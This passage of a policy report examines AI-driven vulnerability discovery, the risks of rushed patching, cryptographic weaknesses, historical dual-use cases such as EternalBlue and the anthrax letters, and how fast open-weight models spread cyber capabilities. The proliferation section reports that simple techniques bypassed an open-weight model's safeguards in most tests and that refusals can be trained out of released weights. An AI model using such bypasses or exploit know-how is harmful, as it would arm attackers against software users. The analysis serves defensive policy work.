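Private firms are also paying for some repairs. In *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Poireault (2026) described one such effort by a subsidiary of IBM, which has opened a related clearinghouse to all its customers. But repairs to shared software are a public good, which leaves a role for public money. In *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, asks policymakers for sustained investment and argues that fixing the latest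 flaws is only a beginning.

Governments have so far taken part in Glasswing mainly by testing models and influencing who gets them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic works with the US government to extend access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic also lets security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, so that customers without direct access can receive a suggested patch or an alert but can't ask the model for an exploit. This weakens the case for giving every hospital its own compute.

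A government with another million pounds for open-source security should therefore usually spend it on maintainers, reviewers and testing before it pays for more searches for flaws. When a maker no longer issues updates for its equipment, replacing the equipment is often the only lasting fix. Britain's new vulnerability centre could do good work with AI tools, but if it only finds flaws, it will add to the backlog of repairs that other people have to make.

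### Attacks that did not happen

The public wants fewer successful attacks, and none of these counts measures that. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, or if attackers had used some of them without anybody noticing.

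Public counts also miss a lot of defensive work. Epoch AI has tracked vulnerability reports from 21 notable organisations, and points out that such data exclude undisclosed flaws. Those include most of the 10,000 that Glasswing's partners reported finding. A count of repairs also doesn't show how many flaws are left. If programmers using AI write more code and check it less, that number could rise even while defenders repair more flaws than ever.

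AI developers occasionally report that their systems helped stop a specific attack. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities* cites Google's account of Big Sleep finding a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and thwarting efforts to exploit it. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. These are the companies' own accounts, and a few successes can't show how often defenders would have caught the attack without AI.

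A fairer test would offer limited scanning and repair help to eligible projects by lottery, then compare how many flaws attackers later exploited in each group. If attackers exploit about one published flaw in 220, as VulnCheck's figures suggest, the test would need roughly 10,000 flaws in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

### The cost of haste

Repairing software quickly can also break it. On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that it uses for classified information. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, explained that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are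 piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The NSA's outage was one of several that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and on 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott also had problems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) passed on reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

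The outages should not all be attributed to AI-led defence. The government and the companies found no evidence that they were linked. Microsoft traced its own to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has connected to urgent patching, and the agency itself spoke of routine maintenance.

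The risk is still real and grows with the number of patches. If each patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 20 a month has a 21 percent chance of at least one outage in a year, and one that installs 100 a month has a 70 percent chance. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials.

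Waiting to patch is also becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, keeping the details secret for a few weeks protects users less than it used to. An organisation can escape this dilemma only by testing patches faster and being able to undo them, which requires spare equipment and staff who understand the system.

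### When the flaw is in the encryption

Weaknesses in encryption are harder to disclose than ordinary software flaws, because there may be nothing to patch. If the underlying mathematics is weak, everyone who uses it has to move to a different method. That can take years, and nobody can organise it in secret. But other governments and criminals also learn from a public warning that there is a weakness to find.

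In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of encryption that some systems still use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

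The companies had told the US government privately, and accounts of its reaction differ. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

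Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues against slowing legitimate research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She says that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that a slowdown won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She favours careful disclosure. Goldwasser co-founded a company in the field, and the AI companies also want to continue their research, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A weak method is replaced urgently only because someone looked for the weakness.

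Her argument is more convincing for finding a weakness than for turning it into a working attack. Defenders can start replacing a method once researchers have good evidence that it is unsafe, and a complete attack mainly adds something worth stealing. The companies seem to partly accept this distinction, since they are withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

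VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. A government that gave researchers a large compute allocation to test this might be funding the attack it feared. Replacing the encryption mostly requires engineers, and the new standards already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several more years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer, and changing their encryption won't protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

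## Historical cases: emergency computing, biodefence laboratories and leaked exploits

The United States has tried parts of this policy before. In 2020 it helped give researchers free supercomputing to fight COVID-19, and for decades it has funded research on dangerous pathogens and collected ways to break into computers. The free computing did no known harm but probably had little effect on the pandemic. The pathogen research and the collection of exploits produced useful knowledge and intelligence, but investigators traced one deadly attack to a government biodefence laboratory, and hostile states used a stolen American exploit in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

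### The COVID-19 computing consortium

In mid-March 2020 IBM suggested to American officials that the owners of large computers should pool them for COVID-19 research. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how government, companies and universities set up the consortium within a week, without formal contracts. Members offered free time on their machines, and researchers applied through a single website. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started two days later.

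The consortium grew to 43 members with more than 50,000 GPUs and over 600 petaflops. (One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Britain's "AI exaFLOPS" count less precise calculations, so the figures aren't comparable.) When the consortium was somewhat smaller, the Department of Energy put the commercial cost of its computing at more than $1 billion. If all 50,000 GPUs had been available, they could have run the million GPU-hours of simulation for GUIDE's first antibody in 20 hours.

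By late 2021 the consortium had reviewed over 200 proposals and supported about 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A team in Tennessee identified three existing drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells, two of which were in clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University simulated airflow through a ventilator shared between patients and applied for emergency authorisation to use the method. A group in San Diego forecast the demand for hospital beds in several counties, and California published the forecasts on an official website.

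These are respectable results, but Brase and colleagues call the near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". They helped to run the consortium and wanted the government to make something like it permanent, so they had little reason to understate its success. The projects on patient care, which could have saved lives most directly, did worse than the others. Brase and colleagues blame inexperience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data and a lack of contact with front-line medical staff. The consortium also supported only work that researchers could publish, which excluded companies with proprietary drugs.

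For these teams, free compute removed only one of several obstacles. Scientists who already used supercomputers in basic biology and drug discovery gained the most. Nobody can say how much compute each result took, because the consortium had no common system for recording use.

In October 2021 the White House published a plan for a permanent version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. Its model was the merchant fleet that the government can call up in wartime. An office would sign agreements with computer owners in advance, decide what counts as an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. Agencies would also need about 20 percent more computing capacity than they normally used. For a machine the size of Isambard-AI,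 that is roughly 1,100 extra GPUs.

The extra chips would do ordinary research between emergencies, so the government would not be paying for idle machines. But in a crisis the reserve would also take over much of the remaining capacity, and the council acknowledged that the consortium had delayed other science this way. The council also judged the consortium's open model inadequate for cybersecurity and other sensitive work.

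Support for the reserve was fairly narrow. Officials received only seven responses to their request for comments, four of them from the consortium's executive committee or its members. The council's next steps were an interagency group, public events and contacts with other reserves. There is little public sign that the government then created the reserve, and the later National AI Research Resource pilot is not an emergency reserve. Michael Kratsios, the official whose support got the consortium started in 2020, is now the White House science adviser behind the $5 billion for AI in science.

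The consortium is an imperfect guide to what AI compute would do today. Most of its projects ran simulations or conventional data analysis. A modern AI model could help a hospital team that had never used a supercomputer, although it could not give the team access to patient records. The consortium also started after the outbreak had begun, while Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will be able to work on countermeasures before an outbreak, when computing can achieve more.

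### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 people who might have been exposed took antibiotics, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than three years.

The FBI spent seven years on the case. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, sent the letters alone. Genetic tests led investigators to a flask of spores that Ivins had created and looked after. They ruled out the other people with access to it, and cited Ivins's unusual laboratory hours just before each mailing. They suggested that he acted partly out of fear that his life's work on anthrax vaccines was about to fail. If so, a biodefence scientist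 attacked the public partly to show that it needed protection. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the link between the letters and the flask was "not as conclusive" as the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but similar mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the attacker had needed.

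GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a later review by Congress's auditors, added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic comparisons. The FBI replied that it had not based its conclusion on science alone, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. Neither review took a position on Ivins's guilt.

These doubts are more about which flask the spores came from than about whether they came from a laboratory collection. All the letters carried the Ames strain, which scientists first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. But laboratories around the world held the strain, and the National Research Council also saw inconsistent traces of its DNA from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. An American biodefence laboratory is therefore the most likely, though not certain,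 source.

The investigation also shows why insiders are hard to police. Few people understood anthrax well enough to help, and Ivins was among the scientists who supplied the FBI with samples for comparison. An earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, had worked at the same institute. Investigators cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, but only after he had been under public suspicion for years.

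The government responded to the attack by spending much more on biodefence. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) put new research spending at $1 billion a year. Agencies, universities and companies each built the high-containment laboratories they thought they needed, but no agency assessed how many the country needed or their combined risk. Counts of these laboratories vary with the definition used. GAO reported in 2007 that the number at the highest safety level had risen from 5 before the attack to 15, including at least one still planned. In 2009 it found seven institutions operating laboratories at that level.

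GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that the number of registered laboratories at the top two biosafety levels rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. GAO argued that more laboratories must mean more total risk, because each has some chance of an accident. White House science officials denied that the risk had grown.

If each laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident nationwide would have risen from 12.7 to 13.9 percent over those two years. But if better equipment had made each laboratory 10 percent safer over the same period, the national risk would have fallen slightly. GAO's reasoning is correct only if the risk per laboratory stayed about the same, which nobody had measured. GAO had a stronger case for measuring that risk, but the national security staff had rejected its proposal for a single body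 to assess the laboratories because they considered it a poor use of resources.

The comparison with AI compute has limits. A programme that only runs models on computers does not add to stocks of spores. Anthrax also does not normally spread from person to person, so even a successful attack affected relatively few people. But if the programme builds laboratories to test its designs, it also trains more people to handle pathogens. And an insider can copy a dangerous design without removing the original, so a stock check will not reveal the theft.

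The biodefence programme probably made the attack possible, but it also helped to contain it. A national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples in three months, and doctors had antibiotics to give to people at risk.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on laboratory versions of the virus that spread more easily between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work to learn whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic.

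The government's biosecurity advisers read the papers before publication and, as the National Academies recount, recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out some experimental details. A month later the two groups and other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The dispute has shaped American policy ever since.

| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| March 2012 | The advisers support publication of revised papers, and the government introduces reviews of dual-use research that it funds |
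| January 2013 | Researchers end their voluntary pause |
| October 2014 | The government stops funding some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses |
| December 2017 | It lifts the ban and adds a special review for the riskiest projects |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a new policy |
| 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment |

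Supporters said the research gave early warning of a danger that had not yet appeared in nature. US officials explained, in a government statement that the National Academies reprinted, that H5N1 had more potential to spread between mammals than scientists had believed. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for worrying genetic changes, and governments had a better reason to prepare vaccines. Critics replied that a virus can become transmissible by many genetic routes, so a list of known changes may miss the next one, and that monitoring was too patchy to make much use of the list.

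The two sides also disagreed about how likely a similar virus was to evolve without the research. If it was likely, the experiments added little danger and gave people some time to prepare. If not, the researchers had created a threat that might never have existed. In the break-even rule, this is a dispute about c, the share of the harm that would not have happened anyway. As in 2012, nobody can estimate c well.

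Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded flu research, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Medical News Today. But he urged researchers to explain the case for such experiments before doing them. When the pause ended, an NIH panel backed stronger safeguards for laboratory workers. However, CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that only one member wanted to move the work to laboratories at the highest safety level.

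No known outbreak or attack has come from the two papers in 14 years. That is only mildly reassuring, because even with a 1 percent chance of disaster every year, there would have been an 87 percent chance of none over that period. The benefit is as hard to show as the risk, because nobody can count the pandemics that monitoring helped to prevent.

The 2026 policy illustrates the drawbacks of strict rules. According to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the policy covers all pathogens, not just those that could cause a pandemic, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for five years. The government has also kept 40 projects suspended since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, fears that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. In *Can We Prepare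 for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) reports experts' warnings that the policy could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

In 2011 the advisers saw the papers only after the experiments were finished, when they could at most restrict publication. A government that allocates compute can ask what a project is for before it starts. Supporters of public computing could make more of this advantage, though it works only if applicants describe their plans honestly and reviewers can recognise the danger, and it doesn't cover researchers who use their own machines. A computer-generated design is less dangerous than a live virus because somebody still has to make what it describes, but people can share it much faster.

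### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years to collect foreign intelligence. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March that year, reportedly after the NSA learned of a theft and warned the company. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and two attacks soon used it.

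| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Days after the patch | 59 | 105 |
| Blamed by the US and UK governments | North Korea | Russia's military |
| Estimated damage | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; up to $4 billion | More than $10 billion |

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The Department of Health later estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. NotPetya looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, which lost up to $300 million.

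The worldwide totals are rough. The $4 billion estimate for WannaCry came from a risk-modelling company and is at the top of the range of estimates, while the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya was a White House assessment. Both totals include damage that would have happened without EternalBlue. NotPetya first entered many companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it could steal passwords to reach computers that had the patch.

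There is better evidence of the exploit's effect on WannaCry. The security company Symantec found earlier versions that were almost identical but lacked EternalBlue. The attackers had used them against only a few organisations. With EternalBlue, the program could spread by itself, and it became a global emergency within a day.

Slow patching was the other cause. A free patch had been available for weeks by the time attackers got the stolen exploit. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected health organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, although they had received warnings to install the patch.

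The American government has a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It published the rules in November 2017, after the two attacks. In outline:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the software's maker reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
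3. Those agencies weigh the danger to the public against the value for intelligence, policing and military operations, as well as the effects on business and foreign relations.
4. If they can't agree, a board from about ten departments and agencies votes.
5. The government tells the maker, normally within seven working days, or keeps the flaw and reviews the decision every year.

The rules favour disclosure but exempt some flaws, such as those a foreign partner shared on condition of secrecy. Outsiders also can't judge how well the process works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a single flaw like EternalBlue in the other 9 percent could do more damage than all the rest. In its first public figures, for the 2023 financial year, the government reported 39 disclosures but not how many flaws it kept. It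 has never said whether EternalBlue went through an earlier version of the process.

There is a serious argument for keeping some flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits and estimated that other people discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. If that rate stayed constant, others would find about a quarter in five years. Keeping a flaw secret would then seldom endanger the public unless someone stole it. If someone did, most of the resulting damage would not have happened without the theft.

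AI weakens this argument. When thousands of people can run similar models over the same code, someone else is much more likely to find any given flaw soon, so keeping it secret protects the public for less time. The intelligence value of a stockpile should also fall, because more of its flaws will be found and repaired.

Unlike defensive researchers, the NSA kept EternalBlue for spying and not to protect Windows. A public programme that reports every flaw it finds would not deliberately stockpile flaws, but it could end up with a stockpile if repairs fall behind. By November 2026 Anthropic held records of thousands of open-source flaws without a known patch. The company had collected them for defence, but a thief could use them for attacks. A vulnerability centre should therefore limit its searches when repairs fall behind, and keep working exploits only as long as someone needs them for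 testing.

### Insiders, stockpiles and secrecy

By the FBI's account, the anthrax attacker used material stored at a government laboratory. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya used EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had stored. Ivins's flask had existed since 1997 and EternalBlue for at least five years. Storage gives defenders quick access to material they may need, but the risk of theft accumulates: if the chance is 2 percent a year, it reaches 18 percent over ten years. Deleting or destroying what a programme no longer uses reduces this risk with almost no effect on its research.

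Facilities also need security against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax attacker had legitimate access to the spores. The source of the EternalBlue leak is still not publicly known, but at about the same time the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of secret files. Prosecutors never showed that he had given them to the Shadow Brokers. The laboratory that held the spores and the NSA both vetted their staff. GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated whether the special vetting introduced in biological laboratories after 2001 worked.

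Secrecy had mixed effects. It kept EternalBlue away from most criminals for years, but it also left Microsoft unable to fix the flaw. In the bird flu dispute, temporary secrecy gave officials time to think. The computing consortium avoided most of these problems by accepting only open research, which excluded sensitive and commercial work. A defensive AI programme will probably need some secrecy, so it will also need inspectors with access to the secret material.

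These cases don't give a rate of failure. People remember them because something dramatic or controversial happened, while thousands of laboratory projects and secret exploits caused no known harm. Other failures may have stayed secret. Even with a complete record of deliberate attacks, the rate would be very uncertain. Suppose 1,000 high-containment laboratories had operated for 20 years and one insider had used their material in an attack. That would be one attack per 20,000 laboratory-years, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one per 3,600 laboratory-years to one per 790,000.

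Accidents and near misses are more common than attacks, so counting them would give a usable estimate sooner. Airlines have long reported such events to improve safety. In 2009 the United States still relied partly on high-containment laboratories to monitor themselves and report their own incidents. A government starting an AI biosecurity laboratory or a vulnerability centre could require confidential reports of lost files, unauthorised access and failed safeguards from the first day, and publish the totals.

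## Measurements of proliferation: how fast and by what routes capabilities spread

Developers keep releasing open-weight models that match older closed ones, so attackers now get strong cyber capabilities within about half a year even if no defensive programme leaks anything. A leak from a state-funded cyber project would therefore mostly give attackers capabilities they would soon have had anyway. This reasoning is much weaker in biology, because nobody has measured how soon others would build the specialised models or make the discoveries that public money might fund.

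State-funded research could spread a capability by five routes: published results, released models, stolen model weights (the files that hold a model's parameters), insiders, and misuse of access that a programme has granted. The damage depends partly on how long attackers would otherwise have had to wait for the capability.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models first matched the best open-weight score and counting the time since then. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, applies this method to an index of cybersecurity ability. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the nearest closed models as GPT-5.4,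 released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

The lag in general ability looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. A publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

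Both lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The gap between the closed release and the open-weight release is more useful to defenders, because it is how long attackers had to wait. For Kimi, whose weights came out on 4 November, that gap was 64 days. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, four to six months after the closed models with similar cyber scores.

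Government testers have found similar gaps. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same Z.ai model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged.

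| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 6 months |
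| AISI, newer cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in cyber, so Barry's and Raschka's figures don't establish that cyber abilities spread more slowly than others. The measured lag also depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and beat two leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so there was no lag on that test.

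Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Raschka's 64-day figure, the real gap would be about four months.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. On CAISI's test of exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent. AISI warned in July that the short lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. They had done so by September, when Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that comparable models had "now arrived", five months after the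 company announced Mythos Preview.

### What the lag means for a head start

A government that gets a new closed model on its release day can expect a head start of roughly two to six months. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, so vetted defenders who receive a model before its public release have longer than that.

Public chips give a state this head start only if it also has a company's closed model or a specialised model of its own. A state that runs only open-weight models on the chips can search far more code than most attackers, but it has no capability that attackers lack.

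A few months is also a short time for repairs. Each week, maintainers have been patching about 23 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. At that rate, they would patch about 500 flaws during a five-month head start and about 210 during a 64-day one. Biological defenders would have more trouble finishing in time, since even Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days. In a few months, however, they could update DNA-screening software or improve an existing detection system.

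Each new generation of closed models brings another head start, so a government could reasonably keep chips and contracts ready to use a new model from the first day. This supports standing capacity more than a one-off purchase.

A head start also ends fairly gradually, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips matched the frontier within a year or less. But renting time on larger machines is already cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models.

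### Published results and released models

Publication spreads capabilities without theft. The best recent measurement of this concerns software patches, which seem to be among the most harmless kinds of defensive research. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser using only fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model succeeded against six recent versions, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

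The experiment shows that a state-funded team could endanger users by repairing a program in public before the update reaches them, though it does not show that criminals have used the same technique. The best safeguard is to shorten the wait, for instance by keeping a fix private until the update is ready. This is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers usually discuss and check each other's changes in public. In biology, researchers can publish their conclusions and restrict the sensitive data to vetted colleagues, as the team that tested DNA-screening software did.

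Public programmes also release whole models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This is a good use of public money for an ordinary language model, because anybody can build on it, but the same policy would spread dangerous abilities if the model had them.

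As a compromise, Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this early access and contrasts it with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks may be enough to find some serious flaws, but it is rarely enough to get fixes onto everyone's machines.

Built-in safeguards add little protection once a model's weights are released. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, so independent evidence is useful. When CAISI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks, the model refused none of them. Better training would not solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights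 can alter the model to remove its refusals. A public funder should therefore test a model for dangerous abilities before release and treat the decision to release it as permanent.

### Stolen weights and insiders

Thieves can turn a closed model into one that its developer no longer controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) set out five security levels, which have become a common yardstick. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

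| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's researchers thought that no developer could yet reach the fifth security level, and that reaching it would require help from governments. Companies have since improved their security but still do not promise to stop every attacker. Anthropic designed the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 against criminals and other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders. The protections therefore leave out some of the people a biodefence or cyber programme should worry about most.

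There is no good estimate of how often thieves succeed in stealing AI technology, but some are clearly trying. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. It adds that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders looking for details of its models' design. Such details can help a rival build a similar model without the weights.

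Public programmes can give thieves more targets. CSIS notes that Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. Installing a model on a government machine protects the government's data from the company, but creates another system to guard. CSIS is more concerned about the planned American Science Cloud, which would share laboratory data with universities and companies. A spy who cannot break into a nuclear weapons laboratory could instead target a partner with weaker security.

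CSIS bases this argument on incentives and does not measure how much the partnerships raise the risk. It recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins the cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the benefit of sharing.

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the system that stores a model's weights, so that a theft takes long enough for somebody to notice. This safeguard works better for larger models. At one byte per parameter and 10 megabits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters would take about nine days, while copying a biological model the size of METAGENE-1, with 7 billion parameters, would take about an hour and a half. Specialised biological models are often small, so the same limit would give a laboratory much less protection than it gives a frontier AI company.

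Insiders can avoid many barriers that stop outsiders. The anthrax case and the earlier leaks of government hacking tools are still the best evidence that insiders matter, but we can't estimate a rate of insider threats from these cases. RAND recommended giving fewer people access to model weights and storing the weights on fewer systems. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 9.5 percent with 1,000 such people and 0.5 percent with 50. Most scientists need only to use a model, so a programme can benefit many people while giving very few access to the weights.

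### Restricting pathogen data

Some researchers would rather keep dangerous abilities out of biological models in the first place. Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* summarises an international proposal to protect a small part of biological data about as carefully as sensitive health records, while leaving most biological data open. The protected data would be those that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Legitimate researchers could still use them, but nobody could post them publicly for anonymous download.

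Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, says the concern is models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude. This matters for public compute because a state-funded biology laboratory is much more likely to train a DNA model than a general chatbot.

Evidence is mixed on whether leaving dangerous data out of training limits a model's capabilities for long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model trained on data from which biological-threat material had been removed. The model kept its general abilities and resisted a considerable amount of later training meant to restore the missing knowledge, but it could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a genome model whose developers had left certain viruses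 out of its training data. Further training on that kind of data restored some of the missing ability.

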